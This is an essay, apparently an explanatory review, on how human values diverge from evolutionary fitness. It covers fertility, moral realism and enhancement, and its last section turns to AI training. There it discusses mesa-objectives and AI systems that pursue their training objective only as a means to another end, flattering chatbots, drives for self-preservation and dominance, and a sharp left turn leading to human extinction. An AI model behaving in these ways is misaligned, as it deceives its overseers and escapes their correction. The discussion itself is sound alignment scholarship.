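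The difference in fertility between foragers and farmers is less certain than this account requires. Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993) re-examined the question in *Is the Fertility of Agriculturalists Higher Than That of Nonagriculturalists?* because data published by Campbell and Wood in 1988 had shown no significant difference.

Even if foragers want fewer children, limiting births may have raised their fitness. Suppose a mother with a two-year-old gives birth again and cannot carry both children on long marches. If she keeps both, each has a 40% chance of growing up, so an average of 0.8 survive. If she keeps only the older child, it has a 90% chance, so she leaves slightly more descendants on average. A couple in a rich country who stop at one child usually don't face this tradeoff, because a second child would almost certainly survive without endangering the first.

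People may weigh children against other goods just as they always have and still leave fewer descendants than they could. This is ordinary evolutionary mismatch, as Sotala accepts when a commenter on his essay points it out. He rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour no longer has anything to do with what selection favoured, and he has a good case. In a 2022 poll he cites, 22% of people had no children and did not want any, while the other 78% either had children or wanted them.

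That poll counts people who want at least one child, but fitness depends on how many children they have. If everyone wanted exactly one child and had one, the population would still halve each generation.

### Eight billion people

Some writers deny that humans have departed from what natural selection favours. Nate Soares, writing about artificial intelligence, had argued that humans eat and have sex without any thought of genetic fitness, and that they invented condoms once they could think about it. In his reply, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell says that Soares criticises a detail of the design and ignores how successfully humans have reproduced. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species, which he treats as a mild success. He adds that if intelligence tended to stop a species from reproducing, we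 might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that had died out that way, and we don't.

The lack of ruins from other species is weak evidence, because there would also be none if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build cities. The size of the human population is harder to dismiss. There are about eight billion people, and by any ordinary measure of abundance the species has done extraordinarily well.

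A commenter on the essay, TekhneMakre, objects that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, not large numbers as such. It favours these genes even if everyone's reproduction falls as they spread, as it did when hawks spread among doves. Such a gene may keep spreading until the species dies out, while a gene that harms its carriers but benefits everybody will disappear.

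Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups and between species, and that a gene that drives its species extinct disappears too. That is true, but species are replaced far more slowly than individuals. TekhneMakre argues that almost all the selection that shaped humans was between genes within a population, so population size is the wrong measure of success.

Another commenter measures success by total body mass and notes that cattle beat humans because people breed them for food. The number of cattle depends largely on farmers, so it is almost no evidence of whether a cow's motives lead it to reproduce as much as it can. Human numbers are similarly limited as evidence, since a population can grow despite a mismatch, as the example of farming showed.

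In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre proposes asking whether people who have few children would obviously have had more if they had tried. For many the answer seems to be yes. Few men are keen to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise a child avoid conceiving one. TekhneMakre is also revolted by the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of oneself, which someone who wanted only to spread their own genes would welcome.

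*A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, notes that sperm and egg banks pay their donors. If people cared above all about spreading their genes, donors would pay the banks. The supplement also says that most tyrants did not use their power to father thousands of children.

Sperm banks are good evidence about what men want, because a donor can have biological children without raising them. They are less useful for estimating how many children men in general could have, because demand for donated sperm is so limited that most men would be turned away if they all tried to donate.

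Cannell points to men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, some for little or no money and some by breaking the law. TekhneMakre accepts that a few such people may be aiming at something close to genetic fitness. But for Cannell it doesn't matter whether an individual fails to reproduce because of an early death or a decision to stay childless. In many species most individuals leave no young, and selection works through such failures.

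A man who dies at fifteen and a man who has a vasectomy at thirty may both leave no children, and the effect on gene frequencies is then the same. But the cause matters to anyone who wants to know what people are trying to do, because only the second man has shown that he prefers something else to having children.

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre has given up the word "misaligned", reasoning that evolution has no goals for anyone to be misaligned with. TekhneMakre's remaining claim is that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced creatures that pursue another. Cannell calls it true but uninteresting that individual humans do not optimise for fitness, so the two hardly disagree about people's aims. Cannell's head count supports a claim about the species, while the vasectomies and unused sperm banks concern aims and behaviour.

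A looser defence of humanity's record is that natural selection, in the widest sense, favours whatever lasts, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of a hill. On this view, a humanity that spread to other stars would be a triumph even if it no longer used DNA. *A lot of people want kids* uses a similar case to argue the opposite. Suppose a treatment replaced all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules that prevented every disease and left the child's personality unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares expect most parents would eventually choose it, which would show that they love their children rather than their children's genes.

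Nobody has faced this choice, so the prediction is a guess, though a plausible one. The same future would count as a success if the criterion is simply continuing to exist, which is so broad that even a rock meets it, but as a complete failure by the criterion that shaped human motives, relative genetic contribution to later generations.

### Selection on fertility today

People who want few children leave fewer descendants to inherit that preference. A commenter on Cannell's essay argues that low fertility must therefore be temporary, because groups with more children, such as the Amish, will replace the rest.

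The rules from earlier sections give a rough idea of the speed. For family size, the covariance term in the Price equation is the variance divided by the average, as in Fisher's theorem. The Chilean women had an average family size of 2.67 and a standard deviation of 1.36, so the variance was about 1.85 and the term is 1.85/2.67, or about 0.7.

The breeder's equation multiplies the selection differential by the heritability of family size. If the heritability were 0.2, an illustrative figure, and men's families varied as much as women's, fertility would rise by about 0.14 children per generation. A population with an average of 1.6 children would get back to 2.1 in roughly 100 years. With a heritability of 0.05, the same rise would take about 400 years.

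Such a calculation assumes that selection acts on the same genes throughout and that nothing else about family life changes. The first assumption is doubtful. Genes that made conception easier would have mattered a good deal when nobody used contraception, but genes that affect how much people want children, or how careful they are, may matter more when everyone uses it. If the genetic correlation between fertility in the two settings were 0.3 and the genetic variance were the same in both, selection that raised fertility by 0.14 in the old setting would raise it by only about 0.04 in the new one.

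The second assumption has been badly wrong in the past. Fertility has fallen by several children per woman within a few generations, far more than selection at these rates could add or remove. Vining thought that most recent changes in human traits came from the environment rather than genes. If later marriage or more expensive housing lowers average fertility by half a child while selection raises it by 0.14, fertility will still fall.

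Geneticists can look for current selection by checking whether people who carry the genetic variants associated with a trait have more or fewer children than others. In several rich countries, people with more of the variants associated with long schooling have slightly fewer children. These variants may not reduce fertility in every setting, since schooling delays parenthood only where people can stay in school. The finding also covers only one or two generations, whose way of life may not last.

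Much of the resemblance between parents and children in family size may be cultural. Another commenter on Cannell's essay suspects that any present selection is mainly among cultures, and notes that a culture can lose members to the surrounding society. Such losses can greatly limit its growth. Suppose 1% of a population belongs to a community whose women have five children each, while everyone else averages 1.6. If all the children stay, the community makes up half the population after about four generations. If half the children in each generation leave and adopt the majority's habits, its share never rises much above a quarter.

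Even in that case, the whole population eventually grows by 25% per generation, because the community keeps adding people to the majority. Low fertility among most people would then not mean that the species was dying out.

A recovery in fertility would not mean that people had begun to aim at fitness. Selection would favour any trait that led to more births, which could be a love of babies, a dislike of contraceptives or a tendency to forget to use them. A woman who has six children because she loves babies is acting on a proxy motive, as a childless man may be when he seeks sex. If someone invented a robot baby that such women found just as lovable, they might have fewer children.

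## What the argument shows about human values

The last step of the argument is that human values do not exactly match the criterion that produced them. People often make the stronger claim that our values are an imperfect product of evolution. "Imperfect" can mean three things. Our values may lead us to leave fewer descendants than we could. They may make our lives worse, or defeat aims we still hold on reflection. Or they may give us false beliefs about what is good and right.

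A woman who decides at thirty to have no children, and is glad of it at eighty, has fallen short by the standard of natural selection. Her decision may still have served her welfare and her considered aims, and most people would not call it a moral mistake. So values can fail as a means to reproduction without being morally mistaken or failing to serve a person's welfare and considered aims.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose a man's jealousy keeps rivals away from his wife, so that he raises six children of his own, but it makes him and his wife miserable and leads him to treat her cruelly. His jealousy has raised his fitness, but it has lowered the couple's welfare and made him behave badly. Even good evidence about how many children people have cannot show whether their values are good for them or morally right.

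### Whether selection's criterion has authority

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that facts about what is do not by themselves establish what ought to be. This is the usual answer to the idea that leaving few descendants is a real failure, like missing a target. For example, the fact that jealousy helped men's ancestors have children does not show that men ought to be jealous. That conclusion also requires the premise that people ought to do whatever helped their ancestors have children, which is itself a value that hardly anyone holds.

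For the same reason, a trait's evolutionary origin doesn't show that the trait is bad. Jealousy and parental love both spread because those who had them left more descendants, so if this history discredited jealousy, it would also discredit parental love. Human nature can be both good and bad, as *Limits to human enhancement* notes, and calling a trait natural doesn't show which it is.

McShea (2023) argues in *Evolutionary Success* that the word "success" always presupposes a standard of value. He lists six places where people look for one: God, nature, reason, culture, the individual, and the feelings that human beings share. In his view, nature can't supply a standard because things in nature simply happen. We can say that nature "values" whatever evolution tends to promote, but only as a metaphor. Even if nature did have values, logic would not require us to adopt them.

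Evolution promotes other things besides fitness. McShea and his colleague Robert Brandon argue that diversity and complexity tend to increase even without selection, because individuals and their parts accumulate accidental differences. McShea lists some twenty quantities that biologists have said increase over the history of life. Biologists have documented the trend with measurements across all life for only three of them: body size, the rate at which organisms use energy relative to their mass, and the number of levels of parts within parts. Nobody thinks human values are defective for not making people larger. Relative genetic contribution has a special role in explaining how adaptations arose, but that gives it no more authority than these other quantities over what people should do.

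McShea warns against changing standards halfway through an argument. A writer might treat population growth as the mark of human success for most of history, then count population control as a further success. This shifts the standard from what evolution promotes to what people like. Calling humanity an evolutionary success because there are eight billion people can lead to the same mistake, since the number of people doesn't measure how well they live.

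Biologists' notion of function sounds more like a standard. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed a theory that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the function, and a heart that can't pump is defective.

On this theory, sexual desire may well have the function of producing children, but it doesn't follow that a couple who use contraception are doing anything wrong. The malaria parasite makes proteins whose function is to help it evade the immune system, and no doctor has a reason to help them work. People do have a reason to keep their hearts pumping, because they want to stay alive, and they would have the same reason if hearts had arisen by accident. Someone who doesn't want children has no comparable reason to make sure sexual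 desire fulfils its function.

A desire that leads to sex but not to children need not be defective. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, and nearly all of them fail to do so, but most have nothing wrong with them.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that people should put their own interests first when these conflict with the spread of their genes. Suppose a gene makes men take risks that kill one in ten of them before they have children, but gives the survivors 20% more children than other men. Carriers average 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as many children as other men, so the gene spreads. A man who cared most about living to old age would be better off without it.

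Stanovich's advice is sound in such cases, but the picture of two opposing sides is only a metaphor, because genes don't want anything. The conflict is between one of the man's motives and his other aims, all of which come from an evolved brain. So the advice can't be to reject every motive that helped spread our genes, because parents would then have to stop loving their children. The man could ask whether he would still want to take the risks if he knew the odds. If he would, the gene's history gives him no reason to stop.

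### A test for improving on evolution

If people's aims differ from what selection favors, some changes to the human body or mind might make people better off even though selection never produced them. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose testing such a change by asking why, if it would be an improvement, we have not already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer.

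One answer is that conditions have changed an old trade-off. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a drug improved people's thinking by raising the brain's energy use by a tenth. That would add 2% to the body's total, or 40 kilocalories for someone who uses 2,000 a day, which is less than half a banana. Needing that extra energy could have been fatal when food was scarce, but where food is cheap, many people would gladly eat a little more to think better. Bostrom and Sandberg give the same answer for the craving for sugar and fat, which people might now safely weaken.

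Another answer is that people value something that reduced fitness. Suppose a drug makes people more compassionate. Selection could probably have produced a similar substance in the body, so more compassion presumably did not improve fitness. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that this is because a very compassionate person is less able to threaten savage revenge, may spare enemies who later return, and helps people who will never reciprocate. Many of us would welcome these effects.

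For example, in a hypothetical band of 21 unrelated people, one man's unusual compassion leaves him with 0.2 fewer children on average and gives each of the others 0.05 more. The band as a whole gains 0.8 of a child (20 × 0.05 − 0.2). But the compassionate man has fewer children than anyone else in the band, so within it the covariance between compassion and reproduction is negative.

A desire can be bad for people even in the environment that shaped it. Jealousy, anxiety and the speed with which people get used to good fortune may have made our ancestors unhappy while helping them reproduce. Mismatch between evolved motives and new environments is therefore only one reason why people's motives fail to serve their welfare.

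The remaining answer is that evolution could not reach the improvement. Before surgery, appendicitis was often fatal, so our ancestors would probably have been better off without an appendix. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed, according to Bostrom and Sandberg. Losing the organ gradually would have meant passing through a more dangerous stage, and natural selection would have worked against each step. A surgeon can remove it all at once. The obstacle here is evolution's lack of foresight, since a planner would accept a worse stage to reach a better one.

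Bostrom and Sandberg require anyone who relies on a difference between values and fitness to explain how the change would have reduced fitness, and to judge that loss acceptable. If a drug improved mathematical ability and nobody could explain why this would have been a disadvantage, the drug might have a serious hidden side effect. Stimulants that reduce the need for sleep are a doubtful case. If sleep only saved energy, cheap food would make it safe to sleep less, but sleep also has other functions that scientists understand poorly.

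### How good a guardian selection is

Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan think that even this test gives evolution too much credit. They reject the idea that selection works like a master engineer whose designs are dangerous to alter. In *Breaking Evolution's Chains* (2011), they argue that unassisted evolution has a severely limited ability to achieve what people rightly value, including their own survival. It also destroys life on a huge scale and often causes great suffering. According to *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing*, they list a dozen of evolution's deficiencies, including that it leaves many features poorly designed and favours survival over optimal design.

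Ageing illustrates the argument well. Natural selection does so little to prevent harm late in life that people over seventy have little reason to trust that their evolved traits are good for them.

The journal version, *Breaking evolution's chains* (2011), also criticises tests that rely on a trait's evolutionary history. Such tests assume that selection has shaped most traits closely to their functions, and what a trait did for our ancestors is at best indirect evidence of what altering it now would do. Powell and Buchanan would instead look at causes and effects in the developing body. For example, a doctor who wanted to give patients the *CCR5* variant that blocks HIV would learn more from what the normal protein does in their bodies than from the ancient epidemics that may have favoured the variant.

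Their criticism of history as evidence is fair, but one can overcorrect. A writer in The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, complains that Buchanan repeatedly treats evolution as something of a justification for tinkering with nature. Hume's gap applies here too, since the wastefulness of selection doesn't make any particular alteration good, just as being natural doesn't make a trait good.

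We have reason to be cautious about changing evolved systems even if evolution is not a master engineer. A living body has many parts that depend on one another, so a careless change is more likely to damage it than to improve it. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, observe that attempts to enhance evolved systems that we understand poorly often fail or backfire. In an earlier chapter, Bostrom and Sandberg mention that even in ordinary medicine, health authorities have promoted drugs and diets, often after large trials, that were later found to be harmful.

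Suppose a new treatment brings a benefit of 1 if all goes well and a harm of 20 if it has a hidden defect. With a 10% chance of a defect, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so it isn't worth the risk. If a convincing answer to Bostrom and Sandberg's question lowers the chance to 2%, the expected value becomes 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.58. These invented numbers illustrate how asking the question can be useful even if natural selection produces mediocre designs. Good clinical evidence could lower the chance of a defect just as well, and Bostrom and Sandberg want to use their question alongside trials.

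Another reason for care with changes that children inherit is that an altered gene may pass to people who live in conditions nobody has predicted, whereas a patient can stop taking a drug. Unlike selection, geneticists can look ahead, but they can foresee little over several centuries.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

None of this bears on whether our values are true. Many philosophers accept realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad, right or wrong, regardless of how anyone feels about them, even after careful reflection. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realism fits badly with what we know about evolution.

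1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. If realism is correct, some truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
3. A realist must either deny or accept that selection's influence is related to those truths.
4. If there is no relation, most of our judgements about value are probably mistaken.
5. If there is a relation, our ancestors must have reproduced more successfully because they recognised the truths. This is a poor scientific explanation.

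Street concludes that we should give up realism and accept that truths about value depend in some way on our attitudes.

Her evidence that selection influenced human values is that people almost everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, help their families, and return favours. The opposite values, such as a duty to harm whoever has helped you, are easy to describe, but no known society is built on them. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help their young and those who have groomed them.

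Street thinks that selection acted on tendencies simpler than moral beliefs, such as feeling a pull to feed one's young, and that these later influenced what people believed on reflection. A moral belief such as "one ought to help those who help you" is probably not heritable, because people who differ over it mostly differ in upbringing and culture. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own. Street thinks that if humans had evolved to feel drawn to do the same, our considered views about killing infants would be different too.

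She presents this evolutionary history as a hypothesis, and it is better supported for some values than for others. Loving one's children would have raised inclusive fitness in almost any environment, but the belief that one should keep a promise to a dead stranger has no such obvious explanation.

Street argues that if selection's influence on our values is unrelated to the truth, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides decide the course. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. One reply is that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street accepts that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but she argues that it can only test some of our value judgements against others. If selection has distorted them all, the judgements we use to correct the others are distorted too.

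A realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street asks how recognising such truths would have helped them. Noticing a predator helps an animal avoid being eaten, but an independent moral truth poses no such danger to an animal that misses it. Nor is every truth useful to know, since most animals would gain nothing from detecting the longest radio waves.

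Her own, simpler explanation is that parents who felt they should care for their children did care for them, so more of those children survived. This works whether or not parents really should care for their children. It also explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, a tendency many now reject, and why nobody thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, a belief that would have been useless to our ancestors.

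Some realists hold that facts about value are ordinary natural facts, in the way that water is H₂O, so recognising them might have been useful. Street asks what determines which natural facts these are. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is roughly what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Suppose that Ann changes so much that, even with full information, she would not want to care about living long. On Railton's view, long life then stops being part of her good. Street counts this view as antirealist because the facts about Ann's good change when her attitudes do, so Street's dilemma doesn't apply to it. If a realist holds instead that these facts stay the same whatever Ann's attitudes, the dilemma does apply, because the realist has to explain how selection led us to identify the right facts.

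### Joyce's version

The philosopher Richard Joyce starts from similar evidence but argues about what we are entitled to believe. Suppose you discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. You should stop being confident that he won until you have checked, because you would have had the belief whether or not it was true. The discovery alone doesn't show that he lost.

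Joyce thinks our moral beliefs are in the same position if evolution explains why we hold them without assuming that any are true. He therefore recommends suspending judgement unless we find independent support for them. Street thinks it far-fetched that most of our value judgements are wrong, and treats this as a reason to reject realism. Joyce is more willing to accept that we may have no moral knowledge.

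### Replies to the dilemma

A realist can defend the claim that our moral attitudes evolved to track moral facts, which is the claim Street finds least plausible. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail and that it is not so implausible. To defend it, a realist needs to say what the moral facts are and how responding to them affected reproduction. If they included facts about what keeps a group cooperating, for instance, ancestors who noticed them could well have had more offspring. But a realist who thinks that moral facts have no effects can't use this example.

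Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that people have reached some moral beliefs by reasoning. Their main example is the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Selection would hardly favour parents who cared as much about strangers' children as about their own, so it probably did not produce this belief directly. Selection did not favour an ability to do calculus either, but people who could reason about more practical matters eventually invented it.

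This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that evolution explains all our moral beliefs, but Street could say that the reasoning started from evolved concerns. People may have begun by caring about their families and then noticed that strangers were not relevantly different. Even if reasoning took them far from their original concerns, that doesn't show that they were moving towards the truth. The reply also defends only some moral beliefs. Selection would favour the belief that we owe more to our own children, so someone who relies on this reply may have to give up that belief.

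Other realists deny that a match between our evolved values and the moral truth would be a coincidence. Even if neither affects the other, a third factor might explain why they agree, just as two clocks can agree because someone set both by the same signal. David Enoch's version of this reply assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led people to value food, safety and cooperation because these helped them survive. If survival is good, these things are good too, at least as means to it, so it is no coincidence that our beliefs about them are roughly right.

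The argument's weak point is its assumption that survival is good, because selection would have led us to accept this whether or not it was true. By the same reasoning, a lion philosopher could assume that it is good for a male to have many cubs and conclude that lions were right to approve of killing other males' cubs.

In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune considers both the case where pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, and the case where this is false, so he doesn't have to assume either. If the claim is true, selection has led us towards many true beliefs by making us seek pleasure and avoid pain. If it is false, a great many of our value judgements are mistaken, and a realist should accept that result. Either way, he argues, Street's dilemma adds nothing to the doubts that realists already had. Neither his argument nor Street's evolutionary evidence establishes whether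 the claim is true.

Katia Vavova objects that the argument proves too much. We need some idea of what moral truth is like to show that selection has probably led us away from it. If we set aside every value judgement because of its origin, we can't tell whether evolved values are close to the truth or far from it. We are left with only the general doubt that we can raise about any way of forming beliefs, including sight, since we can't prove that our eyes are reliable without using them at some point. But if we may keep some of our value judgements, we can use them to check the others, and many will pass.

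Street can answer that sight differs from valuing, because predators are part of the best explanation of why we see them, whereas facts about value need not be part of the explanation of why we care for our children. This difference makes it hard for realists to claim that evolution supports their view, but it doesn't show that our values are mostly false. A narrower argument is more convincing. People who think everyone deserves fair treatment can notice that selection probably favoured distrust of outsiders, and then be more suspicious of their own reasons for such distrust.

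### Moral feelings in new conditions

Street's argument would still work if evolution had foresight. Suppose a breeder knew every future environment and chose our ancestors for how many descendants they would leave in all of them. Judged by number of descendants, our desires would suit modern life perfectly. We could still ask whether what we value is really good, and the breeder's knowledge of future birth rates would not help us answer that.

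Natural selection's lack of foresight supports a weaker claim, that a moral feeling may go wrong in conditions unlike those that shaped it. People's sense of fairness, for example, might have been a good guide to what they owed one another in a small band but might be a bad one in a city of ten million. Even a realist who thinks that moral feelings evolved to track the truth can accept this.

*Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017) quotes Powell and Buchanan's summary of the prevailing view that morality evolved in small to moderate-sized groups of hunter-gatherers because it increased cooperation and reduced free-riding. The article examines how far this origin leaves people unsuited to dealing with weapons of mass destruction, climate change and global inequality.

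Suppose people feel guilt when they can see that they have harmed someone. In a small band, a man who steals food can see who goes hungry. Now suppose ten million people contribute equally to pollution that kills a thousand people. Each is responsible for a ten-thousandth of a death, none of them can see a victim, and hardly anyone feels guilty. The feeling works as it always did, but it no longer responds to a serious harm.

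Evolutionary history can help explain why people don't feel this guilt. But the claim that they ought to feel it, or at least ought to pollute less, depends on the moral judgement that those thousand deaths matter as much as deaths people can see. Someone could reject that judgement and still accept every fact about how guilt evolved.

*Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* disagrees with Powell and Buchanan about how much of our moral psychology is "hard-wired", meaning made up of genetically based traits that appear in normal social conditions. The answer affects what people can do about feelings that are poorly suited to new environments. If teaching and custom can easily extend sympathy to people far away, the problem may not need a biological remedy. If they can't, a law or a tax can still reduce pollution without making anyone feel guilty.

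## The argument from human evolution to trained AI systems

Several writers on artificial intelligence treat human evolution as evidence about machine learning. Natural selection favoured whatever increased reproduction, and it produced people who want other things. If developers train an AI system on some objective, they too may get a system that wants something else, even if it did everything they hoped for during training. (Dan Hendrycks makes a different argument, which Boudry and Friederich discuss in *The Selfish Machine?*: that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance.)

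### From illustration to prediction

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers choose a measure of success. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect that measure, adjusts the parameters to improve it, and repeats the process many times. The developers don't directly choose what the finished network will pursue, or whether it will pursue anything.

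Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the measure of success the base objective. A trained network may itself search for actions that do well by some internal standard, which they call its mesa-objective. If the network is perfectly good at pursuing that standard, the two are related like this:

θ* = argmax E(O_base(π_θ)), where π_θ = argmax E(O_mesa(π | θ))

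Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π_θ for the behaviour they produce. The network behaves in the way that best serves its mesa-objective, and training keeps the parameters whose behaviour scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective therefore affects training only through the network's behaviour during training.

Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will do equally well in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red boxes, the agent that seeks red things will navigate just as skilfully, but to a box. Hubinger and colleagues offered this as a thought experiment, and researchers later produced similar failures in simple video games.

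Hubinger and colleagues also use human beings as an illustration. They warn that the comparison won't stand up to intense scrutiny, and call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

They also suggest why training might favour proxies. Like a human appetite, a proxy saves the system from working out what serves the base objective. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps. A network that pursues the base objective itself may need to model how its proxies contribute to that objective, and this extra machinery is of little use until the rest is in place.

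Later versions of the argument are more confident. Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* points out that people would not feel bound to care about their genes even if evolution could ask them to, and predicts that an AI is likely to treat its developers' wishes the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably pursue something strange and pointless by human standards, and that human extinction would be a side effect.

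*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, compares such an AI to a squirrel. Squirrels hoard nuts by instinct because their ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them could have understood it. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent likewise reinforces whatever mechanism improves behaviour soonest. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases their core claim as the view that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained is little help in predicting what it will want in other conditions.

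The 2019 paper uses evolution to explain how a mismatch could arise, while the 2025 book treats a severe mismatch as the likely result. The book's stronger claim depends on how closely training resembles evolution.

### Genomes and parameters

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human evolution resembles AI training too weakly to support any conclusion about it. Selection changes genomes, but people acquire most of what they know by learning. If a brain makes two adjustments per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them for each generation of selection. Selection never corrects this learning as it starts to go wrong. Developers adjust a network's parameters directly, and Pope thinks they would have no reason to copy an arrangement that leaves learning uncorrected.

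He also argues that ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs, not one system trained in the ancestral environment and tested in the modern one. A person born today learns from modern surroundings from the start. On his account, comparing the two groups therefore can't show what happens when one trained system meets new conditions.

This is a good point about brains, but the genome has not been retrained for modern conditions. It still builds the same sweetness receptors in a city full of sweet shops. The genome may be more like the code and rewards that developers write before training than like a trained network. If so, the human case is more relevant to whether designers can foresee what goals a learning system will develop than to whether a trained network will keep its goals in new conditions.

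Yudkowsky and Soares draw a pessimistic lesson from the same difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model with 405 billion parameters, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, over a thousand times as much. They suggest that the genome was too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, so selection sometimes produced people who simply cared about honesty. Gradient descent can fit far more patterns into a model, so it relies less on that shortcut.

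This is speculative, but it shows that a difference between evolution and training is not necessarily reassuring. Such differences also weaken the analogy, because the less alike the two processes are, the less we can infer from the human case about how far an AI's goals will stray. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise care with biological comparisons.

### Choosing the training cases

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, compares developers to dog breeders, who also choose the environment and decide which behaviour to reward. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprompted, so breeding for a chosen trait can work well. But the essay accepts that superintelligent dogs might not want a future that people would like, and might, for example, replace us with better owners.

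Choosing the environment matters because of a formula much like the one for selection in several environments. If a share f(e) of the training cases are of type e, and L(e) is the network's average error on them, then its total error is

L = Σ f(e)·L(e)

and each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

Δθ = −η·Σ f(e)·∇L(e)

where η is the size of the step and ∇L(e) is the direction in which the error on those cases rises fastest. A type of case that never occurs has an f(e) of zero. The network's behaviour in such cases still changes, but only because it depends on parameters that training adjusted for other reasons. This is the machine-learning counterpart of a correlated response. The island mice changed how they would forage in frost in the same way.

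Developers, unlike natural selection, can shape how a system will behave in situations that have not yet arisen. Pope observes in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution could not penalise a liking for ice cream before ice cream existed. Developers can invent a situation, see what the network does, and retrain it if they dislike the result.

In 1,000 mazes where every door is red, for example, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things both score 1,000. If the developers add 50 mazes with blue doors and red boxes, the first agent scores 1,050 and the second still scores 1,000, so training now favours the first. But the new mazes don't distinguish an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks anything with a handle. Developers, like the plant breeder with a flood forecast, can prepare for a future case only if they have thought of it.

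### Understanding the goal

Our ancestors had no concept of genes, and nothing they saw or heard could have given them one. Hubinger and colleagues note that machine learning seems to differ from evolution in this respect. The difference has since become very clear, because current language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and can define inclusive genetic fitness or describe what their developers want from them.

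A trained model may be able to represent its training objective, whereas early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. This removes one reason human motives diverged from reproduction, but not the others, because a model can describe an objective without pursuing it. A biologist who understands fitness may still use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that represents its training objective and pursues it during training only as a means to another end. The more accurately such a system represented what its developers wanted, the less they could learn about its goals from its good behaviour.

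Training data can also be ambiguous. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it often fails to distinguish helping people from getting them to say they were helped, and they think chatbots that flatter their users have learned the second goal. The selective-breeding essay partly blames the developers, who also trained the models to be enjoyable to talk to.

If developers reward flattery and the system learns to flatter, it has learned the objective they set, and the fault is in the objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this a problem of outer alignment. The evolution analogy concerns failures of inner alignment, in which the system learns a different objective from the one that training rewarded. Flattery is therefore weak evidence for the analogy unless one can show that it came from an inner alignment failure.

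### A designer who went away

Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (January 2025) reviews this dispute and helps separate the issues. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities extend to many new areas while the methods that kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, but he is willing to use it as an existence proof.

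One version of the argument replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. A hundred thousand years ago, Ev gave humans brains that learn, along with drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain. She checked that they reproduced well in Africa and then left them alone. If she returned today, she would find people playing video games, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and using contraceptives.

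Other animals usually become mismatched with their environment because something outside them changes, such as the climate. People caused most of the changes in their own environment by producing ideas, keeping the ones that worked and building on them. Byrnes expects that future AI systems will be able to do this without human help, and will create situations that their training didn't cover. He thinks their abilities would hold up better in these situations than their motives, because experience corrects false beliefs, as when a badly designed bridge falls down, but doesn't correct bad aims in a comparable way.

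Those who disagree with Byrnes argue that it's usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Someone who has no idea how to make a dangerous virus can still be against making one, so an AI that has learned human preferences could apply them to plans that no human has thought of. Byrnes replies that this assumes the AI is firmly motivated to act on those preferences, which is what the two sides disagree about.

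Byrnes takes the objection about supervision more seriously. Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch a system while it works and correct it. They could also try to give it an explicit goal, which Ev never managed to do. Byrnes doubts that people will stay closely involved once AI systems can do research alone, and he leans towards pessimism but doesn't claim to know. His doubts rest on a forecast about how people will build and use AI, which evidence from human evolution can't confirm or refute.

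### Evidence from trained models

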